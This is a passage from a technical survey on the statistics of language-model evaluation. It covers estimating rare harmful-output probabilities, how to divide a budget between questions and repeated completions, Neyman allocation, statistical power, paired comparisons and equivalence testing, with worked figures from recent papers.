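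*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) retested these methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. The tokens tested had probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which Wu and Hilton had measured with 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution. Importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. The activation method never gave zero, but it overestimated the probabilities, and the error grew as the tokens became rarer. A token with a probability of 1 in a billion is the output for only about four of 4.3 billion inputs, so the measured values used as ground truth are uncertain by roughly half for the rarest tokens.

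Parulekar and Liu's method uses splitting, which turns a small probability into a product of larger ones. It sets a series of rising thresholds on a score that measures how close an activation is to producing the token. At each threshold, the method discards lower-scoring activations, copies the rest and moves the copies by small random steps. If one in ten passes each of four thresholds, the estimate is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. For the random steps, Parulekar and Liu assume a heavy-tailed Student's t-distribution with independent coordinates. Their estimates were less biased than those of the older activation method but more scattered, and they traced some severe underestimates to a mismatch between this distribution and the real tail. The activation method did better when the scoring rule penalized underestimates heavily, because it errs on the high side.

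These tests were possible only because the model was small enough to run billions of times. For a large model, researchers would have to look for the same failures at probabilities they can measure directly. If the bias grows as those probabilities get smaller, it will probably be even larger at probabilities too small to measure.

Splitting can also work with access to outputs alone. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply it to extremely long and extremely repetitive answers, and report probability estimates from as few as 200 evaluations. They draw prompts from an artificial distribution built from another model's token embeddings. The estimates vary substantially with the choice of distribution, and Eshra and colleagues say they don't show how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. Splitting also needs a graded score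 that rises as outputs get closer to the rare event. If the behaviour appears without the score rising first, the intermediate thresholds don't help find it, and independent runs can give very different estimates.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Prompts differ in how likely they are to produce a harmful output, and a large deployment will include riskier prompts than a small test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces a harmful output. They use the largest elicitation probabilities in a test to forecast the largest one in a deployment.

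Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and assume that the tail of the scores resembles that of a Gumbel distribution, one of three standard limits for extreme values. The logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score then decreases in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores.

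Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor, where p is the elicitation probability of the riskiest prompt. Suppose p is about 1 in a million for 100 prompts and about 1 in 10,000 for 1,000 prompts. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which is a factor of 2/3. Applying the same factor to each further tenfold increase gives a forecast for p of 0.2% for 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for 100,000.

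Jones and colleagues mainly tested their method on generated requests for hazardous information. To avoid sampling, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which can be computed directly from a model's token probabilities. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the largest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

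The forecasts had a lower average error, 0.17 orders of magnitude, in a smaller test that sampled 100 or 500 completions per prompt and checked for a keyword anywhere in the answer. That measure is closer to real harm, but the sampling takes a lot of compute.

If the assumed tail shape were wrong, the highest scores would show a bend, though ten points are too few to reveal a slight one. A better check is to forecast the maximum of the whole test set from several small random subsets of it. If the forecasts vary widely, the answer depends on which few risky prompts the test happened to include. The method also assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. These checks can't detect a shift between the two, which can happen as attackers adapt. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, while deployed models may receive billions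 of queries.

### How many outputs until the first unsafe one

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) avoids assumptions about the shape of the tail by instead estimating T, the number of completions sampled for a given prompt up to and including the first unsafe one. If completions are independent and each is unsafe with probability p, T follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/p. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the first unsafe completion takes 1,000 samples on average, but there is a 10% chance that it appears within about 105.

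Their method predicts a lower bound on T from the text of the prompt, such that T reaches the bound for, say, 90% of future prompts. A regression model first proposes bounds. The researchers then sample each prompt in a separate calibration set until an unsafe output appears or they reach a preset limit. Among prompts whose limit was high enough to test the proposed bound, they count how often an unsafe output appeared before the bound. They weight each of these prompts by 1 divided by its chance of receiving such a limit, so that it also represents similar prompts with lower limits. Finally, they lower the proposed bounds until the estimated failure rate is at most 10%.

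The guarantee holds even if the regression model is poor or successive outputs influence each other. But it requires that future prompts come from the same population as the calibration prompts and that the sampling limits don't depend on the outputs. A violation would show up as early unsafe outputs on clearly more than 10% of new prompts.

The guarantee is weaker than the nominal 90%, because its formula subtracts an allowance for the finite calibration set. With 1,000 calibration prompts, 95% confidence and the smallest possible weights, the allowance is about 14 percentage points. Larger weights increase it quickly, but they also make high bounds practical. For example, giving one prompt in 100 a limit of 1,000 completions takes only about ten completions per prompt on average, but gives the selected prompts a weight of 100. Checking a bound of 1,000 still means sampling some prompts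 up to 1,000 times. The 90% is also an average over prompts, so the 10% that fail may include all the most dangerous ones.

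## More questions or more completions per question

An evaluator can spend a budget on more questions, which reduce both terms of the variance (V + S/K)/n, or on more completions per question, which reduce only the S term. But questions can be expensive, because somebody may have to write each one, check its answer and build a way to grade it. The best mix therefore depends on prices as well as variances.

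### The best number of completions per question

Suppose each question costs c_q and each completion costs c_s, including grading. An evaluation of n questions with K completions each costs n(c_q + Kc_s), so a budget B pays for n = B/(c_q + Kc_s) questions. Putting this n into the variance formula gives

Var = (c_q + Kc_s)(V + S/K)/B

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on K. One of them, Kc_sV, rises with K, and the other, c_qS/K, falls. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

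K* = √((c_q/c_s)(S/V))

The budget doesn't appear in this formula. An evaluator whose budget doubles should buy twice as many questions and keep K the same.

For example, take evenly spread success rates, so that V = 1/12, S = 1/6 and S/V = 2. If a question costs as much as eight completions, K* is √(8 × 2), or 4. A budget of 1,200 completions' worth of money then allows these designs:

| Completions per question | Questions | Standard error, population mean |
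|---|---|---|
| 1 | 133 | 4.3 points |
| 2 | 120 | 3.7 points |
| 4 | 100 | 3.5 points |
| 8 | 75 | 3.7 points |
| 12 | 60 | 4.0 points |
| 16 | 50 | 4.3 points |

Using half or twice K* completions per question raises the variance by at most 12.5%, whatever the prices and variances are. K* depends on the square root of S/V, so an estimate of S/V has to be wrong by a factor of four to put K* off by a factor of two. A pilot of 100 questions with two completions each would usually be accurate enough.

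After an evaluation, researchers can check whether K was close to K*. At K*, completions account for the same share of the cost as of the variance, which is one third in the example. If completions took most of the money but contributed little of the variance, the next evaluation should have more questions and a smaller K.

### What counts as the cost of a question

If questions cost nothing extra, as when the evaluator draws them from a large existing pool, K* is zero and the best choice is K = 1, the smallest possible value. Because K must be a whole number, one completion remains the best choice until (c_q/c_s)(S/V) exceeds 2. With S/V = 2, a second completion is worthwhile only if a question costs more than a completion. S/V is smaller when the model solves most questions either almost always or almost never, which lowers K*.

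If an evaluator tests M models on the same questions, the cost of each question per model drops to c_q/M, and K* falls by a factor of √M. In the example, K* falls from 4 to 2 with four models and to 1 with sixteen. K* also halves if human grading makes each completion four times as expensive.

With a fixed benchmark, the evaluator should run every question once before repeating any, and after that can only increase K. As K grows, the standard error for those questions falls towards zero, but the standard error for the population mean can't fall below √(V/n).

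### Diminishing returns from repeated completions

Miller's rule is to raise K until S/K is much smaller than V. For evenly spread success rates, he calculates that raising K from 1 to 2 cuts the variance by a third, from 1 to 4 by half, and from 1 to 6 by five ninths. The table compares these reductions with the effect of using the same number of completions on new questions.

| Completions, relative to one per question | Variance removed by repeating the same questions | Variance removed by adding questions |
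|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 4 times | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 6 times | 5/9 | 5/6 |
| No limit | 2/3 | All |

Miller's rule doesn't include prices, so it is most useful when the number of questions is fixed. With S/V = 2, ten completions per question bring the standard error within 10% of its lower limit, and twenty bring it within 5%. If the evaluator can buy more questions, the best number of completions per question under the cost model is usually smaller. At K = 4 in the worked example, S/K is still half of V, but the money for a fifth completion reduces the standard error more if it is spent on new questions.

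A theoretical result about training also supports the conclusion that no number of completions makes up for too few prompts. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, study reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce outputs that a learned reward model scores highly. They bound the sampling error of a policy's measured performance by the sum of two terms, one proportional to 1/√n from sampling n prompts and one proportional to 1/√(nK) from sampling K completions per prompt. Going from one completion per prompt to infinitely many therefore halves the bound, and so does using four times as many prompts. The bound depends only on the range of the scores, not on V and S, so it can't be used to choose K.

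In *Scoring What Matters*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) compared a small model with later checkpoints of itself, using another model to grade answers from 1 to 10. They sampled 64 completions per checkpoint for each of 64 test prompts. In one training run, the last checkpoint scored 0.32 points higher than the original model, with a standard error of 0.021 from sampling completions alone. When the choice of prompts is also taken into account, the 95% interval runs from 0.23 to 0.42, which implies a standard error of about 0.048. Completions therefore contribute about a fifth of the variance, and their share is similar in the two other training runs. Even an unlimited number of further completions on the same prompts would narrow the interval by only about 10%.

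Extra completions are worth more when two models answer the same questions, because differences in difficulty then partly cancel out.

### Removing completion variance without sampling

Some evaluations don't need repeated completions. If a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single token, the evaluator can read the model's probability for the correct token and use it as the score. Miller points out that this score equals the success rate p_i, so S disappears and the variance is V/n. With evenly spread success rates, one calculation per question removes two thirds of the variance, as much as infinitely many completions would. In the worked example, it would reduce the standard error from 3.5 points to 2.5, because the budget would cover 133 questions and there would be no completion variance.

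The method requires access to token probabilities, which some providers don't offer. The evaluator also has to add up the probabilities of all tokens that a grader would accept, such as the same letter with and without a space before it. The method removes all the randomness from sampling only when the model answers without writing out its reasoning. If the model reasons first, using the probability of the final answer as the score removes the randomness of the last step, but that probability still depends on the reasoning that the model happened to sample.

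Lowering the temperature instead of sampling more completions can turn completion variance into question variance. In the earlier true-or-false example, the worked budget gives a standard error of 4.3 points at temperature 0, compared with 3.5 points for four completions per question at temperature 1. Reaching 3.5 points at temperature 0 would take 200 questions and cost 50% more.

Lowering the temperature does sometimes reduce the total variance, but then it also changes the estimand. In the earlier example where temperature 0 raises the average score from 2/3 to 3/4, the standard error for 133 questions with one completion each falls only from 4.1 points to 3.8. An evaluator who wanted the score at temperature 1 would get a slightly narrower interval, but for the score at temperature 0. Zhang and colleagues likewise treat the model's behaviour at each temperature as a separate thing to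 evaluate. Temperature 0 is the right setting if users will run the model at temperature 0.

### Giving uncertain questions more completions

So far every question has received the same number of completions. This seems wasteful, because a question that the model always solves needs only one completion, while a question that it solves half the time needs many. Let σ_i be the standard deviation of a single score on question i, and m_i the number of completions for that question. The variance that completions contribute to the benchmark score is then (1/n²) Σ σ_i²/m_i. For a total of N completions, it is smallest when

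m_i = N σ_i / Σ_j σ_j

This is the Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. For yes/no scores, σ_i is 0.5 at a success rate of 50%, 0.3 at 90% and 0.1 at 99%, so a question with a 50% success rate gets five times as many completions as one at 99%.

The evaluator still has to average the question means with equal weights, because pooling all the completions would give the uncertain questions more influence on the score. For example, if a model always solves half the questions and solves the other half 50% of the time, its true score is 75%. With one completion for each easy question and seven for each uncertain one, the pooled average would be about 56%.

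Even the best allocation often gains little over equal allocation. Equal allocation needs as many completions as the Neyman allocation multiplied by the average of σ_i² over the square of the average σ_i. With evenly spread success rates this factor is 1.08, so a perfect allocation would need about 7% fewer completions. In the worked example, it would reduce the total variance by only 2.5%, because two thirds of the variance comes from the choice of questions, which allocation doesn't affect.

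The gain is larger if many questions have no completion variance. *When and How to Pilot* (2026) shows that with two groups, equal allocation has at most twice the variance of Neyman allocation, and reaches that ratio only if one group has no variance. The ratio can be higher with many questions. If nine in ten questions always get the same score and the rest have equal variance, equal allocation needs ten times as many completions as Neyman allocation for the same precision.

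### When the pilot answers all agree

The evaluator doesn't know σ_i in advance, so Jo and Wilson propose a two-step procedure. The evaluator first collects a few answers to every question and calculates the standard deviation of each question's scores, then divides the remaining budget among the questions in proportion to these estimates. Jo and Wilson's σ_i measures how much scores vary across rephrasings of a question, but the procedure works the same way for repeated completions of one prompt.

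Its weakness is that a question gets no further completions if its pilot answers all get the same score, because the estimated standard deviation is then zero. With three pilot completions, this happens 25% of the time for a question with a success rate of 50%, and 73% of the time for one with a success rate of 90%. If success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, half of all questions get no completions beyond the pilot.

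These early stops also bias the score. Suppose a model answers each question correctly 90% of the time, and the budget allows an average of ten completions per question, including three in the pilot. About 73% of the questions get three correct answers in the pilot and stay at 100%, while about one in a thousand get three wrong answers and stay at 0%. The rest share the remaining budget and average about 87%. The benchmark score is then about 96% instead of 90%. A larger budget doesn't fix this, because the questions with perfect pilots get no more completions. Giving every question ten completions uses the same budget and produces an unbiased score.

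The evaluator can reduce the problem by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each pilot before calculating the standard deviation. Three correct answers out of three then count as four out of five, which gives an estimate of 0.40, and two out of three count as three out of five, which gives 0.49. No question is left out, but the allocation becomes nearly equal and the potential saving shrinks. To remove the bias completely, the evaluator can give every question at least one completion in the main sample and calculate the score from the main sample alone. If discarding the pilot data is too wasteful, the evaluator can combine the pilot and main-sample means, using weights that are fixed in advance and identical for all questions.

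Zhang and colleagues are similarly cautious. When a sample has zero variance, they report it but never treat it as evidence that the true variance is zero. In one example, two models give identical answers to a prompt in all 64 paired draws. A conservative 95% bound still allows an average difference of 0.5 points on the ten-point scale, and reducing this bound to 0.05 points would take 663 identical pairs.

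A pilot can also lead to a poor allocation when the estimated variances are not zero. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (2022) simulated two-group experiments with a pilot of 20 observations and a main sample of 1,000. When outcomes were normally distributed with the same variance in both groups, the estimated Neyman allocation had a mean squared error 2.9% higher than equal allocation did. This loss is small, but when success rates are evenly spread, even the ideal allocation could gain only a little.

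Zhang and colleagues tested a related method that chooses which existing completions to grade when the budget can't cover all of them. They used a small graded pilot to predict where their estimates of the missing scores would be least accurate, and graded more of those completions. At the same budget, the method was not consistently better than choosing completions uniformly at random.

Equal allocation is therefore a sensible default. Neyman allocation is worth considering if earlier runs showed almost no variance on a large share of the questions and every question still gets some new completions. Some methods update the allocation after each batch of results instead of relying on one pilot, but then the sample sizes depend on results throughout the run.

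### What repeated runs cost

Repeated runs are most common, and their limits matter most, on small benchmarks. The table shows standard errors for a benchmark of 30 questions, again with evenly spread success rates.

| Runs of all 30 questions | Standard error, same questions | Standard error, population mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 points | 9.1 points |
| 10 | 2.4 points | 5.8 points |
| 64 | 0.9 points | 5.4 points |

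Two runs of the same model would typically differ by several points, and gaps of 10 points would not be unusual. Averaging 10 runs removes most of this variation. Going from 10 runs to 64 makes the score on these 30 questions much more precise but barely improves the estimate of how the model would perform on other questions.

Researchers differ widely in how many answers they sample per question. Jo and Wilson sampled 20 from small open models but only 5 from GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which they had to reach through OpenAI's paid API. They advise evaluators who can't afford to run a whole dataset to use at least three rephrasings per question and spend the rest of the budget on more questions. They also advise against sampling the same rephrasing repeatedly. A new rephrasing averages out completion noise as well as a repeat would, and also averages over the effects of wording.

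A very tight budget leaves no room for repeats. The system in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewrites a prompt, tests the new versions on a fixed set of questions and keeps the best one. It tests each version once on each question. With 10 questions from SuperGPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level knowledge, the standard error of a score is about 15 points. The system therefore uses 16 calls to measure the standard deviation of the scores, then uses enough questions to bring the standard error down to about 10 points, which takes about 23 questions for SuperGPQA. Using more questions leaves fewer calls for further rounds of rewriting. With a budget of 250 calls and two new versions per round, the system can run 11 rounds with 10 questions but only 4 with 25.

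Liu and colleagues also repeated their experiments with three random seeds. For one of their models, the average score over seven benchmarks had a standard deviation between seeds of 0.5 to 1.9 points, depending on the rewriting method. This variation includes more than completion noise, because each seed can also lead to a different final prompt. A standard deviation estimated from three seeds is also very imprecise. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true value runs from about half the estimate to six times it.

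Completions can be very cheap. Zhang and colleagues paid $2.29 to sample and grade 8,192 completions, or about 0.03 cents each. They drew 16 completions per prompt from each of four versions of a small model, using 128 prompts. In the runs for which they itemise costs, grading accounted for nearly three quarters of the total, so leaving it out of c_s would have made c_s far too low. Scoring identical answers only once can reduce grading costs, but it made almost no difference here because 8,170 of the 8,192 answers were distinct. It would help more with short answers.

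Agent evaluations can cost far more per attempt. A single attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack could use up to 100 million tokens. At $0.30 per million, roughly what Zhang and colleagues paid for their grading model's input, an attempt of that length would cost about $30, or around 100,000 times as much as one of their completions. K* depends on the ratio of c_q to c_s, so a high price per attempt is not enough reason to run each task only once. If building a new simulation costs as much as running eight attempts, and S/V is 2, the best number of attempts per simulation is still four. On a small budget, it is then better to build fewer simulations and run four attempts at each.

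## Comparing two models or two conditions

Two models, or two wordings of the same prompt, will usually get different scores in a finite sample even if their true rates are equal. A researcher therefore needs a rule for deciding when a difference is more than chance, and enough data to detect the differences that matter.

### Precision and power

Researchers usually compare two models or conditions with a significance test. They divide the observed difference by its standard error to get a z-score, and call the difference significant if the z-score is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If there is no true difference, the test will still find a significant one 5% of the time, and this probability is called the false-positive rate, α.

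Power is the probability of a significant result when a true difference of a stated size exists. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a design detects with a stated power, usually 80%.

Precision is a different matter, because it depends only on the standard error. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. But if the true difference is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the estimate lands below the threshold half the time, so power is only 50%. For 80% power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

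minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.80 × standard error

A study that measures a difference to within ±5 points therefore has a minimum detectable effect of about 7 points, and reducing that to 5 takes twice as much data. Compared with 80% power, 90% power takes 34% more data and 95% power takes 66% more. These figures apply if the researcher fixes the sample size in advance and tests once, since testing repeatedly while data arrive raises the false-positive rate.

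### Two conditions on one prompt

Suppose a researcher samples n completions of one prompt under each of two conditions, with true rates p₁ and p₂. The two samples are independent, so their variances add up. Setting the difference δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

n = 2.80² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/δ²

For 50% against 60%, this is 7.85 × 0.49/0.01, or 385 completions per condition. A slightly more careful formula in Sabr Research's *Power Analysis for Benchmark Design* gives 388, because it accounts for the test's threshold being calculated as if both rates were equal. So the comparison takes about 390 completions per condition, or 780 in total.

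Ninety-seven completions are enough to estimate a rate near 50% to within 10 points, but a comparison with 97 completions per condition would miss a 10-point difference 71% of the time.

The same formula applies to the UK AI Security Institute's two checkpoints, which completed a simulated attack in 3 and 6 of 10 attempts. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, detecting the difference would take about 42 attempts per checkpoint. With ten each, Fisher's exact test would detect it only 12% of the time.

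Some published studies report such calculations. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), which tests whether emotional narratives change a model's decisions, sampled 20 completions per condition. It reports a minimum detectable effect of about 44 points for a single condition, although its formula gives 42. *Capable but Careless* (2026) tests whether computer-use agents leak private information. Its main experiment, with 117 cases, could detect differences of 11.7 points with 80% power. A second experiment, with 50 cases, could detect differences of 17.2 points.

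### Pairing and Miller's formula

When two models answer the same questions, both tend to score lower on the harder ones, so part of the question variance cancels out in the difference between their scores. To benefit from this, the researcher subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question and calculates the standard error from these n differences.

Let x_A and x_B be the two models' success rates on a question. The question variance of the difference is

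ω² = Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2Cov(x_A, x_B)

Completions from the two models are independent given the question, so their variances don't cancel. With completion variances σ²_A and σ²_B, and K_A and K_B completions per question, Miller gives the number of questions as

n = (z_(α/2) + z_β)² (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B)/δ²

For a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, z_(α/2) is 1.96 and z_β is 0.84. In one example, Miller assumes that ω² is 1/9 and that there is no completion variance, as when the evaluator scores token probabilities. Detecting a 3-point difference then takes 969 questions, so Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.

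The number of questions needed rises steeply if the models' answers to the same question vary. With a completion variance of 1/6 for each model and one completion per question, the sum in brackets goes from 1/9 to 4/9, and the comparison takes about 3,900 questions. Ten completions per question would reduce this to about 1,260.

If the number of questions is fixed, the formula gives the minimum detectable effect instead. For 198 questions, the size of the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, Miller calculates that this effect falls from 13.2 points with one completion per question to 7.5 with ten, and would fall only to 6.6 with unlimited completions. These figures apply to claims about the population of questions. If the claim concerns only these 198 questions, ω² drops out of the formula, and the minimum detectable effect with ten completions per question is 3.6 points.

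In the example, Miller derives ω² = 1/9 from success rates with a variance of 1/12 each and a correlation of 0.5, but those values give ω² = 1/12. A correlation of 1/3 would give 1/9. With a correlation of 0.5, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 730 questions without completion variance and about 3,600 with one completion per question, so the conclusion hardly changes.

In this example, pairing reduces the variance per question by only 11%, from 1/2 to 4/9, if each model answers each question once. With unlimited completions, it reduces the variance by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9. Pairing also raises the ratio of completion variance to question variance from 2 to 3, so the best number of completions per question for a given budget is somewhat higher for a comparison than for a single score.

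### Only disagreements count

With yes/no scores and one completion per question, the difference on each question is 1, 0 or −1. If the models disagree on a share d of the questions, the variance of these differences is d − δ², which is close to d when δ is small. The number of questions needed is then about 7.85 × d/δ².

The standard test for such data is McNemar's test (1947), which ignores questions that both models get right or both get wrong. If the models are equally good, each remaining question is equally likely to favour either one. In the typical case described in *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026), a model and its compressed version each have an accuracy of about 50% and disagree on 10% of questions. Treating their scores as independent would make the standard error 2.2 times too large. Using a one-sided version of the test, Kübler and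 colleagues found clear evidence (p = 0.00002) that one form of compression made Llama-3.1 8B worse, although its accuracy fell by only 0.79 percentage points.

| Comparison of 80% and 82% accuracy | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6,039 |
| Paired, models disagree on 25% of questions | 4,904 |
| Paired, models disagree on 15% | 2,941 |
| Paired, models disagree on 7% | 1,372 |

These figures from Sabr Research show that the minimum detectable effect depends on the two models as well as the benchmark. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) makes the same point about video question-answering methods. A gain of 3.0 points from a kind of change that altered few answers was stronger evidence than a gain of 3.5 points from a kind that altered more.

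A very small benchmark may produce too few disagreements for any test to find a significant difference. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) compares versions of an AI agent on 60 tasks. Even if every disagreement favours the same version, an exact test needs at least six for significance at the 5% level, because five would all go the same way by chance 6.25% of the time. With 60 tasks, the test would have only a 7.9% chance of detecting a change that fixed 5% of tasks and broke none, and an 80% chance would take 157 tasks. A true improvement of 10 percentage points, which the paper describes as the minimum detectable effect for 60 tasks, would give six or more disagreements only 56% of the time.

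The analysis also has to match the design. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) searched for biases that models don't mention in their reasoning, and reports 52 with an average size of 3.4 points. Only 35 of these have a 95% interval that excludes zero. One likely reason is that the paper's plan was based on McNemar's test, but its intervals were calculated with the Agresti-Caffo method, which is meant for independent samples.

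### Measurements on real benchmarks

The formulas require variances that most researchers don't have before they run an evaluation. Wang measured them with what he calls the all-pairs method. For each benchmark, he took every pair of models with published question-level results and calculated the paired standard error of their difference. Where the data included several completions per question, he split that error into a question part and a completion part. The analysis covers more than 100,000 pairs.

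The total was surprisingly predictable. On most benchmarks, the paired standard error of A − B was about the same as the ordinary standard error of A alone:

SE(A − B) ≈ SE(A) = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is A's accuracy. Wang explains this with a simple model in which success rates follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution and both models have the same success rate on each question. Question variance then cancels completely. Each model's completion variance is p(1 − p)/2, and the two add up to p(1 − p).

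Under this rule, detecting a 3-point difference near 50% accuracy takes about 2,200 questions with one completion each. Miller's example needs many more, 3,900, because the results of real models agree more often than those of his two hypothetical models. For the 500 programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, the minimum detectable effect is about 6.3 points with a paired comparison, compared with 8.8 with an unpaired one.

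Wang also found that completion variance usually exceeds question variance in paired comparisons, at least at ordinary temperatures of 0.7 to 1. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, the standard error from questions was typically less than half of that from completions. Averaging several completions per question therefore helps much more in a comparison than in the measurement of a single score. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, for models near 50% accuracy:

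| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Observed difference needed for p < 0.05 | True difference detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6 points | 11 points | 15 points |
| Unpaired, averaged completions | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| Paired | 4 | 8 | 11 |
| Paired, averaged completions | 1–2 | 2–4 | 3–6 |

The last column follows from the factor of 2.80 and is not in Wang's table. He calls the 2 to 4 points a minimum detectable difference, but a true difference of that size would be statistically significant only about half the time.

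A second example compares two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using SWE-bench Verified. An unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference. A paired analysis gave a z-score of 1.7, which is not significant, and averaging each question's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. Averaging compares stretches of training rather than single checkpoints, which is reasonable if the aim is to choose between training methods.

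All of Wang's data are correctness scores, so the rule may not hold for graded quality or rates of harmful behaviour. He also doesn't correct for related questions, which could make the true standard errors larger. Even in his data, the rule gives a standard error that is too small when models are close to guessing on multiple-choice questions, because their errors then look more like independent ones.

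### What low power does to published results

The concern about power is older than current language models. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) found that many language processing experiments were too small to reliably detect improvements of the size they reported. One example is MRPC, a task in the popular GLUE benchmark that tests whether models can tell if two sentences mean the same thing. Its test set had 1,725 items and an estimated minimum detectable effect of 1.62 points, but the average claimed improvement was 0.63 points. The paper estimated that 46% of the published comparisons it studied had adequate power.

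Small studies miss real differences and exaggerate the ones they find. Card and colleagues give the example of a population in which 65% of people prefer system B to system A. With a sample of 25 people, the power is about 30%, and the result is significant only if at least 18 of them (72%) prefer B. Every significant result in favour of B therefore overstates its lead. In the earlier comparison of 50% with 60%, with 97 completions per condition, the observed difference must be about 14 points or more to be significant.

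A study planned from the difference seen in a pilot can end up with too small a sample. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) used a pilot of 42 pairs, with success rates of 59.5% and 78.6%, to plan a sample of 92 per condition. If the true difference had been 10 points instead of 19, that sample would have detected it only 29% of the time, and about 360 per condition would have been needed. The final study ran 468 pairs, but they covered only 36 tasks, and the number of tasks was not based on a calculation. It is safer to plan for the smallest difference that would matter and use the pilot only to estimate variances.

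For similar reasons, Card and colleagues advise against calculating power afterwards from the observed difference. Kotawala (2026) comes close to doing this in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, which divides the number of questions in a benchmark by the number needed to detect the observed gap with 80% power, and calls the gap unresolved if the ratio is below 1. By this measure, 11 of 40 comparisons on one public leaderboard and 4 of 9 on another were unresolved. As Kotawala acknowledges, the ratio for a single pair contains no information beyond the p-value. Requiring a ratio of at least 1 is the same as setting a stricter significance threshold, a z-score of at least 2.80 or p below about 0.005. A ratio below 1 doesn't mean that the models are equal.

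### Why a non-significant result does not show equality

A test can fail to find a difference because there is none or because the sample is too small. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) reports a difference of 0.009 between two ways of storing a language model's memories, with 172 paired cases and p = 0.46. The minimum detectable effect was about 0.033, and detecting a true difference of 0.009 would take 10 to 15 times as many cases. The paper rightly concludes that its data can't distinguish a small effect from no effect.

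The confidence interval is more informative than the test here. It runs from −0.014 to 0.033, so a large effect in either direction is unlikely, but the true effect could be several times larger than the estimate.

A very large sample can make a trivial difference statistically significant. Wang gives the example of two models answering true-or-false questions, where one has a 60% chance of being right on every question and the other has a 61% chance. With enough completions, the difference is certain to become significant. Yet both models would score 100% if each gave its most frequent answer over many attempts. Somebody has to decide how large a difference matters, because a p-value doesn't measure that.

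### Planning for equivalence

To show that two models, A and B, are practically equal, the researcher first declares an equivalence margin m, the largest difference that would not matter. The standard procedure then uses two one-sided tests, each with a false-positive rate of 5%. One tests the hypothesis that B is worse than A by m or more, and the other tests the hypothesis that B is better by m or more. The researcher claims equivalence only if both tests reject their hypotheses, which happens when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −m and m.

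If the true difference is zero, the estimate has to fall within m − 1.645 standard errors of zero. A normal estimate falls within 1.28 standard errors of its mean 80% of the time, so the margin must be at least 1.645 + 1.28 = 2.93 standard errors. For a paired comparison, this gives

n = 8.56 × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B)/m²

With the variances from Miller's example, showing that two models' scores differ by less than 3 points takes about 4,200 questions with one completion per question from each model, or 1,400 with ten. For two conditions on one prompt with rates near 50%, showing that the rates differ by less than 10 points takes 429 completions per condition, slightly more than the 388 needed to detect a difference between 50% and 60%.

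Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, provides tables of the sample sizes needed to compare a model with its compressed version. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, compression typically changed whether the answer was correct on 14% of questions, and the table gives 2,164 questions to certify that the two models are equivalent within 2 points. The calculation uses a multiplier of 0.84 where it should use 1.28, so 2,164 questions give 60% power, not the stated 80%. Reaching 80% takes about 3,000. Singh also writes that detecting a 2-point difference takes more questions than certifying equivalence, but it takes slightly fewer, about 2,750, once the equivalence calculation is corrected.

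These sample sizes assume that the models are exactly equal, which is optimistic. If the true difference is half the margin, the required sample is nearly three times as large, because the interval is more likely to cross the limit. A researcher who expects a small loss from compression should include that loss in the sample size calculation.

*The Paradox of Robustness* set a margin of ±3 points. Across 14,618 decisions, it found an average effect of 0.3 points, with a minimum detectable effect of 2.2 points. This implies a standard error of about 0.8 points and a 90% interval of at most ±1.3 points around the estimate, well inside the margin. But the calculation treats all decisions as independent, even though the study sampled each condition 20 times.

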